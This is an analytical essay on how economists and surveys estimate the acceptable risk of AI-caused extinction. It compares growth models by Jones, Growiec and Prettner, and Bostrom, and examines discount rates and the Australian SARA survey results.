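During Covid-19, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over 20 years, that would justify spending roughly 5% of GDP a year if the spending removed the whole risk.

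The full model drops that last assumption. People choose how much income to divert to safety over ten years, and the catastrophe either happens or doesn't at the end of that period. Jones values the remaining life of an average American at 180 years of consumption, which is $10 million divided by $56,000. In the baseline, where half of a 1% risk is avoidable, spending the recommended 15.8% of GDP every year lowers the risk to 0.67%.

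Changing one assumption at a time moves the answer less than one might expect:

- If a life is worth $5 million, the best share is 8.3%, and at $15 million it is 20.2%.
- If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, the share falls to 5.9%.
- If people also care about one future generation as large as today's population, it rises to 29.5%.

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with random values, including a baseline risk from zero to 2%. The average share was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was small or the spending did little good. With risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

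These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's value of life. In the baseline, spending 15.8% of $56,000 a year for ten years comes to about $88,000 a person. This lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. Even removing all the avoidable risk would be worth only $50,000. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 draft, which measures the value of life in years of consumption but spending as a share of a ten-year period. The July slides use the same equations and get the same results.

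If we measure both in years, the first dollar of safety spending in the baseline saves lives at a cost of about $16 million each, so the best amount to spend is zero. With a 5% risk, the median answer in the survey of AI researchers, the same dollar saves lives at about $3 million each, and the best share is about 8% of GDP. Heavy spending can therefore be justified only if the risk is larger, safety work is more effective or we give some weight to future generations. The simpler estimate of 5% of GDP a year doesn't have this problem, but it is an upper limit for a 1% risk because it assumes the money removes the danger completely.

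## Choosing the discount rate and whose lives count

The weight we give to future generations affects how much extinction risk is acceptable and how much to spend on safety. It enters the growth model through the effective discount rate, r, which depends on time preference, deaths and births. Deaths raise r because fewer of today's people will be alive to enjoy later years, while births lower it because they add people who will.

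Jones sets r at 2%, with 1 percentage point from mortality and 1 from time preference minus the birth rate. This value fits two different decision-makers. If a planner counts everybody and the population is constant, the birth rate equals the 1% mortality rate, so time preference must be 2%. Somebody who counts only people alive now leaves births out and needs a time preference of 1%. With γ = 2, both get the same extinction-risk cutoff of 4.9% for 10% growth.

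### What experts recommend

In *Discounting disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) surveyed academics who had published on discounting in leading economics journals. They asked which values an international organisation should use for public projects whose effects last more than 100 years, and 185 people gave numbers. For time preference, the median answer was 0.5% a year and the mean was 1.1%. The most common answer was zero, and 38% chose 0.1% or less, but one respondent went as high as 8%.

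The right value for r in Jones's formula is the survey's median time preference of 0.5%, not its best-known figure, a median social discount rate of 2% that more than three-quarters of the experts found acceptable. The 2% rate applies to money and already allows for people getting richer. In the simplest theory, the rate for money is time preference plus γ times the growth rate. The survey's medians of 0.5% for time preference, 1 for γ and 1.6% for growth give 2.1%. Jones's formula allows for rising wealth through the utility function, so using 2% there would count it twice. The 0.5% rate is a quarter of what Jones's baseline implies for a planner who counts everybody.

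If we put the experts' median time preference and γ into Jones's formula, with a constant population and v at 6, the cutoff for 10% growth is 62%. If we use their means instead (1.1% and 1.35), it is 13%. Nobody asked these economists about extinction, and presumably few of them would endorse 62%.

The ethical case for a time preference of zero is that people's welfare matters equally whenever they are born. The philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey called any other view "ethically indefensible". At a time preference of 2%, a death 100 years from now counts for about a seventh as much as a death today, and a death 500 years from now counts for about a twenty-thousandth as much. In *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, Nesje, Drupp and colleagues put the same questions to philosophers who had written on the subject. The median time preference was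 zero, though only 15 of the 29 respondents gave a numerical answer to any question.

Some of the experts disagreed. One philosopher thought it acceptable, and often required, to care more about people who are closer to us. An economist wanted to defer to people's own preferences, which include some impatience. A zero discount rate can also require extreme sacrifices from people alive today, because even a tiny benefit that lasts forever would outweigh those sacrifices.

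Among experts who favoured a positive rate, the most common reason was that humanity might not survive. This risk is separate from impatience, so even someone who agrees with Ramsey should include it in the rate. One economist suggested about 0.2% a year. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) cites Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of extinction by 2100, of which AI accounts for about ten percentage points. That leaves about seven points for all other causes, or roughly 0.1% a year. With no time preference and a constant population, r would be about 0.1%.

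### Why curvature decides which way discounting works

One might expect a more patient planner to accept less risk, since extinction destroys the whole future. With log utility, the opposite is true. The formula for the cutoff simplifies to

δ* = (g_AI − g₀)/(v × r + g_AI)

where g_AI is growth with AI and g₀ is growth without it. A lower r makes the bottom of the fraction smaller and the cutoff higher. The table compares this with more sharply curved utility, for 10% growth and no change in mortality. It keeps v at 6, since only the planner's patience towards later generations changes.

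| r | Log utility | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 24% | 10% | 5.7% |
| 2% | 36% | 10% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 50% | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| 0.5% | 62% | 6.2% | 2.2% |
| 0.1% | 75% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

Lowering r makes both the benefits of AI and the loss from extinction larger, so the effect on the cutoff depends on which grows faster. Under log utility, if AI makes consumption grow 8 percentage points faster, the gap between life with AI and life without it widens by 0.08 points a year indefinitely. When r falls from 2% to 1%, the total benefit per person quadruples from 200 points to 800, while welfare without AI, which is what society puts at risk, rises only from 350 to 800.

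With γ = 2, utility without AI eventually almost catches up with utility with AI. After 200 years of ordinary growth it reaches 6.98, against a ceiling of 7. Each later year adds almost 7 points to what extinction would destroy and next to nothing to the benefit of AI. When r falls from 2% to 1%, the benefit grows from 16.7 points to 24.2, while welfare without AI doubles from 325 to 667. With no discounting, faster growth would be worth only 40 points in total, while extinction would destroy an infinite amount. The cutoff therefore falls to zero as r does, whereas under log utility it rises towards 80%.

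This makes the choice of γ even more important for a patient planner. At r = 4%, the cutoff for log utility is about four times the cutoff for γ = 2, but at r = 0.1% it is about 140 times as high. With γ = 1.5, by contrast, the cutoff hardly changes between 4% and 1%, so people who disagree about discounting within that range can still agree on an acceptable risk. (Very high discount rates lower the cutoff for γ = 2 as well, since AI's benefits take time to arrive, but this happens only above about 5%.)

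### Longer lives

Jones also considers an AI that both speeds up growth and halves mortality, from 1% a year to 0.5%, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With 10% growth, the lower mortality raises the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk from 4.9% to 29% for γ = 2, from 1.9% to 26.5% for γ = 3, and from 35% to 57% for near-log utility.

The effect is large because the model caps the value of extra consumption but not the value of extra years of life. Jones describes mortality and extinction risk as "in the same units". If AI halved a 1% annual chance of dying from ordinary causes, people could face a new 0.5% annual chance of extinction and still be as likely to survive any given year as before.

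In the one-time gamble, halving mortality lowers the discount rate r from 2% to 1.5%. With γ = 2, the ceiling term rises from 350 to 7/0.015, or 466.7. Subtracting a shortfall of 8.7 leaves 458, so the cutoff is 1 − 325/458, or 29%. If AI halved mortality but had no effect on growth, the cutoff would still be 26%.

Low discounting makes this effect much stronger. Jones lowers time preference minus the birth rate from 1% to −0.45%, for example with a time preference of 0.55% and a birth rate of 1%. If AI brings a singularity but doesn't change mortality, the cutoff for γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, consistent with the previous argument. If AI also halves mortality, the cutoff rises to 91%. In that case, r falls from 0.55% without AI to 0.05% with it, which makes the future worth 11 times as much.

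A result like this should make us suspicious. If Jones had chosen a time preference of 0.5%, the median in Drupp and colleagues' survey, r with AI would have been exactly zero, making welfare infinite and any risk short of certain extinction acceptable.

The fixed birth rate causes the problem. If people keep having children at the same rate but die at half the rate, the population grows by 0.5% a year forever. After 1,000 years it would be about 150 times as large. Most of the benefit therefore comes from extra people in the far future, and only a small part from today's people living longer.

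Jones anticipates this worry and answers it with a simpler case. Suppose a fixed number of people are born each year, everyone lives equally long, and the planner doesn't discount. Doubling the length of life then permanently doubles the population and therefore total welfare, so the planner should accept a risk of up to 50%. Jones concludes that the fixed birth rate is not important.

That is right about the direction of the effect but not about its size. If we keep the number of births per year constant in Jones's own examples, the 29% cutoff falls to 21%, and the 91% cutoff falls to 34%. If people who live longer have fewer children, so that the population stays constant, AI adds no years of life in total. A planner who only adds up welfare values one life of 200 years the same as two lives of 100, so the first cutoff goes back to 4.9%.

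AI could also lengthen the future by reducing the risk of extinction from other causes. Suppose r is 0.1% and consists entirely of such risks. An AI that permanently halved them would double humanity's expected future, and the cutoff for γ = 2 would rise from 0.5% to about 50%. Growiec and Prettner point out that AI could design vaccines and enforce nuclear disarmament, but also that it could design pathogens, so it isn't clear that the other risks would fall. For a very patient planner, whether they fall matters more than any gain in consumption from AI.

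### Extinction that comes later

Jones's gamble is over at once. Growiec and Prettner, two economists based in Warsaw and Vienna, also allow for an AI that serves people well for decades before it kills them. They describe the future as a series of forks. AI that can do all economically valuable work either arrives or doesn't (with probability p₁ that it does). If it arrives, it may take over the main decisions (p₂). After a takeover, its goals may conflict with human survival from the start (p₃). If they don't, the AI may still be impossible to correct when circumstances change or its goals drift (p₄). The chance of doom is therefore

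p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are 50%, this comes to about 19%. The authors don't try to estimate the true figure. They ask how much risk a planner should accept for faster growth after a takeover, given growth of 1.75% without one. In their preferred case, γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3% and AI raises growth to 30%. The answer depends on how extinction enters:

- If AI is certain to cause extinction on a known date, that date must be at least 196 years away.
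- If extinction can only happen immediately, its probability must be below 0.28%.
- If there is a 0.003% chance of immediate extinction, the chance that an uncorrectable AI causes extinction after 50 years must be below 1.2%.
- If the annual risk keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner should never accept the AI.

Here, as in Jones's model, a lower discount rate can raise or lower the acceptable risk of immediate extinction, depending on the utility function. With log utility and 30% growth, lowering the rate from 5% to 0.2% raises the acceptable risk from 34% to 88%. With γ = 1.5, the same change lowers it from 0.28% to 0.08%. The paper's explanation, that a more patient population would accept more risk, fits only the log utility case. When extinction comes at a known later date, a more patient planner is always stricter. With γ = 1.5, the minimum wait rises from 118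 years to more than 3,500.

The 0.28% is far below Jones's cutoffs mainly because Growiec and Prettner place a much higher value on life. Discounting and growth explain little of the difference. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, rather than choosing ū to match what people pay for safety, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. With γ = 1.5, the value of a year of life, v, is then about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's calibration. By Jones's arithmetic, that is a VSL of nearly $700 million. Resetting v to 6 and changing nothing else raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%.

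The second half of the paper assumes AI is coming anyway and calculates what share of consumption people should give up, every year and forever, to remove the danger. It does this only for log utility, on the grounds that higher values of γ would lead the planner either to refuse AI or to give up almost everything. The table shows the shares for a 10% risk of immediate extinction.

| Discount rate | 5% AI growth | 10% AI growth | 30% AI growth |
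|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 97% | 99.8% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 79% | 87% | 98% |
| 3% | 71% | 76% | 87% |
| 5% | 69% | 72% | 81% |

These figures follow a simple formula. For a risk p of immediate extinction, the share is

1 − e^(−p(v + g/r))

where g is growth with AI. Faster growth and lower discounting both make the future more valuable, so both raise the share. The value of a year of life is about 11 in the log case, which is much closer to Jones's figure, and using 6 instead would lower the 87% only to 80%.

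Giving up 87% of consumption would be ruinous at first, because people would have to live on an eighth of what they have now. But with 30% annual growth, they would be back at today's standard of living in about seven years. The same planner would accept a 45% risk of extinction if the only alternative were to do without AI. These choices are consistent because, under log utility, a future with AI is valuable enough to justify both taking a large risk to get it and giving up much of today's consumption to protect it.

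The payments are less extreme for smaller risks. If there is a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of extinction after 50 years, the share worth giving up at 30% growth is 25% with a discount rate of 3%, but 96% with a rate of 0.2%. With the 3% rate, even 5% growth justifies giving up about 15%. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. But their shares, like Jones's simpler estimate of 5% of GDP, are upper limits that assume complete success.

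### Counting only people now alive

Many people would say that extending the life of someone alive today is worth more than the birth of someone new. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) takes this view to its limit and counts only people who already exist. The choice is surprising because Bostrom, a philosopher, is best known for earlier work on existential risk and the importance of future generations.

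The simplest version compares years of life. People have on average about 40 years left. If AI cured ageing and kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching AI then raises life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

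The 97% figure depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. With Bostrom's middle value for time preference, 3%, the formula gives about 44%. People may also value extra years less when they already expect many. If each year were worth the same, a coin toss between doubling your remaining life and dying immediately would be a fair bet. Bostrom accepts that few people would take it, so he adds curvature to the value of a longer life. With his preferred curvature, the break-even risk for a doubled lifespan falls from 50% to about 40%.

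The limits also differ from person to person. If AI adds 20 years to everyone's life, someone with 10 years left should accept a risk of up to 67%, but someone with 60 years left should accept up to 25%. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want AI sooner than people who are young and comfortable.

To compare the two ways of counting, we return to Jones's model with γ = 2 and v = 6. The second column gives the discount rate before mortality. A rate of 0.1% represents a planner who has no time preference but allows for other causes of extinction.

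| Whose welfare counts | Discount rate | Cutoff for 10% growth | Cutoff if mortality also halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 1% | 4.9% | 29% |
| People now alive | 0% | 3.5% | 52% |
| All generations, constant births | 1% | 3.5% | 28% |
| All generations, constant births | 0.1% | 0.5% | 46% |
| All generations, constant population | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

If AI only makes people richer, a patient planner who counts all generations should accept much less risk than people thinking of their own lives. If AI also makes people live longer, the two can accept surprisingly similar risks, but only if the extra years increase the total population. Someone who cares about all generations but doubts that longer lives will increase the population should accept almost no risk.

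The two views differ even more about waiting. With Bostrom's mortality figures, about 22% of the people alive today would die during a ten-year delay. If the risk of launching now were below about 21%, even removing it completely would not make up for those deaths. The planner with a discount rate of 0.1% in the table loses so little from ten years without AI's extra growth that the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* also finds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more risk than humanity should, although a risk of a few percent can be a rational gamble even for humanity.

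In Bostrom's model, a short delay is often best when existing people can choose the launch date. If the risk is 50% today and safety work lowers it by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years without discounting and 11.3 years with a time preference of 3%. Impatience lengthens the wait because the extra centuries of life count for less. But impatience can shorten the wait if AI also makes life much better, since people want the improvement soon.

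The mathematician Olle Häggström was appalled by *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and objects in *Full speed ahead!* that it leaves out future generations and could encourage AI companies to rush. Bostrom says in a preface to the forum version that other important factors would have to be considered before deciding which timeline is best overall. A defender of the approach argued in the forum discussion that concern for existing people may be one part of a more plausible view, and that it makes sense to study the parts one at a time. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it means the 97% figure can't serve as an acceptable risk for anyone who also cares about people not yet born.

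Häggström also objects that, even if only existing people count, they care about more than their own years of life. Bostrom considers that the old care about their grandchildren and the young about their grandparents, and suggests that the two roughly cancel out. But this covers only people who are already alive, and many of them also want humanity to continue after they are gone. Häggström thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and guesses that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of extinction for the chance to live to 1,000.

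## Putting the same bargain through both methods

Half of the Australians in the SARA survey refused a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for an end to climate change and 20 more years of life, a much smaller benefit than Häggström had in mind. Jones's model gives a maximum acceptable risk for that offer and also covers the survey's choice between advanced AI now and safer AI later. Neither Noetel nor Jones applies the model to the survey's questions, so the figures that combine the model and the survey are new calculations.

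They use the 2023 version with v = 6, r = 2%, and annual growth of 2% without AI and 10% with it. An r of 2% suits respondents who are thinking about people alive today. I first treat the survey's "catastrophic" risk as extinction, then check how much the results depend on that assumption.

### Waiting for a safer AI

In SARA, 80% of respondents supported a 10-year delay that would cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%. With log utility, adopting now gives a 95% chance of a future worth 550 points, for an expected value of 522.5. If society waits, the ten years before adoption are worth 55.3 points. The future after adoption is worth 560 points when it starts, because people have grown a little richer by then. Discounting reduces this to 458.5, and the remaining 0.5% risk reduces it to 456.2. Waiting is therefore worth 511.5 points in total, less than the 522.5 from adopting now, so a planner with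 log utility should adopt now.

| γ | Adopt now at 5% risk | Wait 10 years, then 0.5% | Wait 50 years, then 0.5% | Never adopt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 522.5 | 511.5 | 422.5 | 350.0 |
| 1.5 | 352.9 | 360.0 | 341.1 | 333.3 |
| 2 | 324.6 | 334.8 | 326.6 | 325.0 |
| 3 | 306.6 | 318.7 | 316.4 | 316.7 |

The ten-year wait becomes worthwhile once γ passes about 1.15. Noetel reports that 50-year delays also had majority support, but not how much they would reduce the risk. If the reduction were the same as for the ten-year wait, the planner would reject a 50-year delay at γ = 1.5 and barely accept it at γ = 2, switching at about 1.9. So if respondents weighed these questions as the model does, four-fifths of them have a γ above 1.15 and more than half have one above 1.9. That agrees quite well with the central value of 2 from the outside evidence.

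The full model is also stricter than the earlier shortcut, which left out growth. Ordinary growth during the wait leaves less for AI to add, so the highest cutoff consistent with supporting the delay falls from 25% to about 22% for a ten-year delay and from 8% to about 6% for a fifty-year one.

I wouldn't put much weight on the agreement about γ, though, because it depends on what respondents pictured. If they pictured a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, Jones's planner would treat a 5% chance of it as a 0.5% chance of extinction. With so little risk to remove, waiting even ten years would make sense only if γ is above 4. If they pictured an AI that also halves mortality, adopting it now would be slightly better than waiting ten years at γ = 2 (435 points against 430), and at γ = 3 as well. Noetel's summary of the delay question mentions no benefits, so respondents had to supply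 their own.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* uses a model that assumes AI cures ageing. Under this model, with a starting risk of 5%, it is best to launch at once if safety work lowers the risk by 10% a year. Even if the risk halves every year, the best wait is under seven months. SARA's offer amounts to a fall in risk of about 21% a year. On Bostrom's undiscounted numbers, the average person can expect 1,330 years of life if AI is launched now and 1,094 if it is launched in ten years, so the policy that 80% of Australians supported would reduce their expected lifespans by more than two centuries each.

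Distorted probabilities also change the results. With the weights from Tversky and Kahneman's formula, even the log planner should wait ten years (502 points against 489), and the γ at which a 50-year wait becomes worthwhile falls from 1.9 to about 1.35. A majority for delay might therefore reflect how people perceive small risks more than how quickly consumption loses its value.

### Twenty more years of life

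The refusals of the 1% gamble are much harder to explain. In Jones's model everyone faces the same chance of dying each year, so life expectancy is 1 divided by that chance. Going from 80 years to 100 means cutting mortality from 1.25% a year to 1%. With impatience at 1%, that lowers r from 2.25% to 2%. Growth stays at 2% either way, since the survey didn't offer higher incomes. With γ = 2:

1. Without the extra years, welfare is 7/0.0225 − 1/0.0425, or 287.6.
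2. With them, it is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04, or 325.
3. The cutoff is 1 − 287.6/325, or 11.5%.

The cutoff is 12.5% with log utility, 11.8% with γ = 1.5 and 11.3% with γ = 3. The cutoff never drops below 11.1%, however high γ goes. The bargain offers more years of life at much the same standard of living, so the value of a year multiplies both the gain and the loss and almost cancels out.

Raising the value of life, v, doesn't lower the cutoff either, for the same reason. Doubling v to 12 leaves the cutoff at 11.3%. Impatience could lower it to 1%, but only with a discount rate of about 24% a year. At that rate, a year of life a decade from now counts for less than a tenth as much as the coming year.

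Matching the survey's wording more closely widens the gap. The offer included solving climate change, which can only raise the cutoff. If that added 1% to welfare, the cutoff would be 12.4%. If "catastrophic" meant the death of a tenth of humanity, the planner would accept the offer even if the catastrophe were certain, since 90% of 325 is still more than 287.6. The assumption of constant mortality also gives everybody 80 years left to live, which makes 20 more years look like a modest gain. For somebody with 40 years left and a time preference of 1%, the cutoff is 27%, compared with Bostrom's undiscounted 33%.

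So 11.5% is a cautious prediction, and half the sample wouldn't take 1%. To make the median respondent indifferent at 1%, extinction has to count for 11.5 times the welfare that the model assigns to it. (With a multiplier K on the loss, indifference requires K × 1% × 325 = 325 − 287.6.)

A multiplier that large would also overturn the result for the delay question. If extinction counts 11.5 times as much, a planner with log utility should wait fifty years, not just ten, by 411 points to 234. Every value of γ in the table would then produce the majority's answers, and the apparent agreement on γ ≈ 2 would be a coincidence.

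### What could account for a factor of eleven

Confusion about small probabilities may explain much of the gap between the two methods. If respondents treat a 1% risk as if it were about 4%, as Tversky and Kahneman's formula implies, a multiplier of only 2.9 is enough to make them refuse the bargain.

Other people may have been objecting to the question. Large-scale refusal isn't peculiar to AI. Health economists have dealt with refusals for decades, because they routinely ask people to trade length of life against quality of life. In a time trade-off, respondents say how many years they would give up to avoid an illness. Some, usually called *zero-traders*, won't give up any. In *Impact of caregiver and parenting status on time trade-off and standard gamble*, only 46% of 50 non-caregivers and 23% of 30 caregivers would trade any time to avoid one of the health states.

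But people who refuse one trade don't necessarily refuse on principle. *What utility scores do mental health service users, healthcare professionals*, an online survey of about 120 people, found that 20% would give up no years of life to avoid the side effects of medication, while only 5% would give up none to avoid psychosis. Only five participants refused in every scenario. Most of those who refused a trade were weighing the illness, and decided that avoiding the milder problem wasn't worth giving up any of their life. If the same holds for AI, outright protest explains a small share of the refusals, though extinction might provoke more protest than side effects do.

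Distrust is an obvious candidate in Australia. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) puts that majority at 65%, up eight points since 2023. In the Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), a report by a group that wants stronger rules, 46% said the risks of AI outweigh the benefits. Noetel reports that 57% cited privacy concerns as a barrier to using AI, and 32% cited distrust of the companies that make it.

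None of these polls asked whether a promised benefit would arrive, so they can't tell us how much of the gap distrust explains. We can work out how much distrust it would take. If respondents believe the 20 years will come with probability q, and otherwise life goes on as before, the cutoff is

1 − 1/(1 + 0.13q)

because the full prize raises welfare by 13%. To get down to 1%, q must be below 8%. Somebody who thinks the benefit has an even chance of arriving still has a cutoff of 6%. Distrust could also apply to the stated risk, but a respondent would have to read "1%" as more than 11% for that to be enough by itself.

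Modest confusion and distrust together make refusal more likely than either does alone. Suppose someone perceives a 1% risk as 4% and gives the benefits an even chance. Their cutoff is 6%, so a multiplier of just over 1.5 on their aversion to extinction is enough to make them refuse. If they give the benefits less than about a one in three chance, they'll refuse even without any special aversion to extinction. I find this mixture more plausible than any single explanation, though the published results don't confirm it.

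### Extinction as a loss beyond one's own death

The multiplier might also reflect a considered judgement. Respondents may well think dying with everybody else is far worse than dying alone, a difference Jones leaves out of the model.

The simplest reason is concern for people not yet born. A respondent might give the remaining lives of people alive today the same value as in the model, but also care about later generations, who would gain nothing from the prize and lose everything in an extinction. The cutoff falls to 1% if the respondent values those generations about twelve times as much as the remaining lives of everyone alive today. That isn't an extreme view for people who hope humanity will last thousands of years. It is close to the view of the patient planner who counts all generations and expects longer lives to leave the population unchanged, and that planner should refuse any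 risk for this prize.

Psychologists would need to study whether ordinary people think along these lines. The Future of Life Institute's *the psychology of existential risk* (2019) recommends studying both what people expect to happen if humanity survives and how valuable they think different futures would be. The two matter separately because a respondent who expects a short or miserable future has little reason to apply a large multiplier, however much they care about their descendants.

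### Extra years that are worth less

The last possibility is that the model's error is in how it values the gain, not the loss. Apart from discounting, Jones's planner values the 20 extra years in proportion to their length, but people might regard the first 80 years as what matters and the next 20 as a pleasant extra. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* uses a curvature of 0.26 for years of life, a typical value in health economics. For a person with 40 years left, this curvature lowers the undiscounted cutoff from 33% to 26%.

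Lowering it to 1% would require a curvature of about 0.975. Someone with those preferences would take at most a 1.7% risk of death to double their remaining life, and at most 8.4% to live another 1,400 years. If their VSL were still $10 million, an extra year at the end of life would be worth only about $6,200 to them, compared with Jones's $250,000. That seems too low, but a survey could at least check it without mentioning AI.

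### Evidence that would tell these apart

The most useful comparison would be a medical version of the same gamble: a treatment that kills 1% of patients immediately and adds 20 years to the lives of the rest. In Jones's model, this gamble is identical to the AI offer for someone who counts only their own life. Health economists ask such questions in a format called the *standard gamble*. In *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place*, for example, an interviewer offered patients a choice between a guaranteed middling result and a gamble between the best and worst results, then worsened the odds step by step until the patient preferred the guaranteed result.

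If half the sample also refused the treatment, the prospect of extinction would explain little of the refusal, and we'd have to look at how people handle a 1% chance or how they value the extra years. If nearly everyone accepted the treatment, those two explanations would look doubtful. We could distinguish between most of the other explanations with two more variations, one that lowers the AI risk to 0.01% and one that tells respondents to assume independent scientists have confirmed the benefits.

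| Main cause of refusals | AI risk lowered to 0.01% | Treatment that risks only the respondent's life | Benefits confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion about small numbers | Little change, unless a dot chart shows how small the risk is | About as many refusals | Little change |
| Protest against the question | Little change, even with a chart | Far fewer refusals | Little change |
| Distrust of the benefits | Fewer refusals | Far fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
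| Special aversion to extinction | Fewer refusals | Far fewer refusals | Little change |
| Extra years worth little | Fewer refusals | About as many refusals | Little change |

The real results would be messier, since several causes probably operate at once and respondents may ignore an instruction to trust anybody. The differences could still be large enough to detect. If 933 people were split evenly between the AI offer and the treatment, the random error on the difference in refusal rates would be about six percentage points.

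A further question could measure the multiplier directly. Respondents would be asked which is worse, a 10% chance that they alone die or some smaller chance that everyone does, and the second figure would be lowered until they can't choose. A person who counts only their own life should settle on 10%. An answer of 0.9% implies a multiplier of about 11, which would be enough to explain the refusals without assuming confusion or distrust. The question involves no benefits or technology company, so distrust of AI shouldn't affect the answer much.

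### Putting all the questions to the same people

The comparison so far is between Australians' answers and predictions from parameters that come mostly from Americans. A better design would calibrate the model separately for each respondent. Respondents would answer questions about gambles over lifetime income, which give γ, and about paying for small cuts in their risk of death, which give v. They would then state the highest extinction risk they'd accept, and researchers could compare each person's answer with the model's prediction for that person.

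A respondent who accepts an even chance of doubling their income or losing a third of it, but refuses when the possible loss is a half, has a γ between 1 and 2. If they would also pay $800 to remove a one in 10,000 risk of death, their VSL is $8 million and v is 5 by Jones's arithmetic. For an AI that raises growth to 10%, their predicted cutoff is then between 6% and 40%. A stated cutoff of 5% would be nearly consistent with that range and one of 1% would not, but the range is so wide that many respondents' answers would fall within it however they arrived at them.

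For 20 extra years of life, the same answers predict a cutoff between 11.6% and 12.8%. Errors in γ and v hardly affect this prediction, so the longer-life gamble is the better test of whether the model describes people at all. The income gamble is better for testing whether γ matters in the way the model implies. If it does, respondents who are cautious about income should state much lower cutoffs for faster growth but about the same cutoffs for longer life, whereas a general dislike of gambling would lower both.

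Noise in the income answers would blur this pattern, and researchers would need to repeat those questions some months later to estimate how much. They should also randomise the order of the questions, because people who have just spent 20 minutes pricing small risks may treat extinction as just another risk, and people who start with extinction may be more anxious when they answer the rest.

### A precedent from road safety and health

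Economists who put a monetary value on safety have tried something similar. When people are asked what they would pay to cut a tiny risk of death, they have to judge both the risk and the loss, which are each hard to judge. Carthy, Chilton and colleagues (1998), in *On the Contingent Valuation of Safety and the Safety of Contingent Valuation*, split the task for road accidents into steps, so that nobody had to price a tiny risk directly, and "chained" the answers together. Suppose a driver would pay £500 to avoid an injury that was otherwise certain, and thinks that injury is as bad as a one in 4,000 chance of death. Multiplying £500 by 4,000 gives a VSL of £2 million.

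The original study had only 167 respondents, but several British government departments came to use values that drew on it. Balmford, Bateman and colleagues (2019), in *The Value of Statistical Life for Adults and Children*, ran a series of tests on the method. In the first, 99 students in a laboratory said what they would pay to avoid risks of a temporary stomach complaint, of temporary blindness and of losing £75. The risks varied in size and format, with some written as 1 in 10 and others as 100 in 1,000. Even with practice questions and diagrams, the students had basic problems giving consistent values.

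A survey of 300 parents then compared direct questions with chained ones in a single sample, for the parents' own lives and for their children's. The values for children were significantly higher. A later, nationally representative survey of 996 parents tested the chaining itself. Some estimates went from a minor illness straight to death, while others included a major illness in between. If people's answers are consistent, the extra link should make no difference, but Balmford and colleagues found anomalies. They concluded that economists still lack a robust method, although they thought chaining had many advantages over direct questions.

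An AI survey could use this method by adding one more link, from a person's own death to everybody's. This is the multiplier question again, and it would spare respondents from judging a small probability, an unfamiliar technology and the end of humanity at once. But errors multiply with each link. If people overstate each comparison by half, two links inflate the result by a factor of 2.25 and three by almost 3.4, a sizeable part of the gap the survey would be meant to explain.

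The £75 question is also worth borrowing because its answer is easy to check. A one in ten chance of losing £75 costs £7.50 on average, so most people should offer about that much to avoid it, and the same amount when the odds are given as 100 in 1,000. If a respondent offers £5 in one format and £30 in the other, there is little reason to trust the difference between their answers of 1% and 0.1% to the extinction questions that follow.

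## Deciding how much weight each method's answer deserves

Even if every respondent answered consistently, or a model had flawless data, a government would still have to decide whether to follow the result, because nobody gains the right to expose everyone else to a risk just by estimating accurately how much risk is acceptable.

### The case for asking

The main reason to listen to people who answer a survey about AI is that they are among those who would die if it went wrong. Koessler and colleagues list the consent of the people affected as one possible test of whether a risk is acceptable. They also point out that numerical limits tend to reflect the principle of utility more than fairness or individual rights. Jones's model is based only on utility, but a survey respondent can reject a risk because the gains would go to somebody else, or because extinction seems worse than 8 billion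 separate deaths.

Regulators already act on reasons like these. American oil and gas facilities face stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. Dutch nuclear rules allow an accident that kills ten people once in 100,000 years, but one that kills 100 only once in ten million years, so an accident ten times as deadly has to be 100 times as rare. In Jones's model, it would only have to be ten times as rare. (The Dutch rule wasn't designed for extinction. Extended to 8 billion deaths, it would allow one extinction in about 6 × 10²² years, which is trillions of times the age of the universe.)

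A survey result isn't the same as consent, though, because nearly half the public may have refused a risk that the median respondent would accept. In the invented survey, 70% of people accept a 0.1% risk, 50% accept 1% and 20% accept 10%. A simple majority rule would allow a risk of up to 1%. If a government wanted two-thirds of the public to agree, the limit would fall to roughly 0.15%, and if it wanted 80%, to somewhere below 0.1%. We can't determine from the survey which majority to require.

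Requiring everybody's consent doesn't work either. Someone with a fatal illness that AI might cure hasn't consented to a ban, so no policy has unanimous support. Refusing an operation mainly affects the patient, but refusing AI for the whole world also denies it to people who want it.

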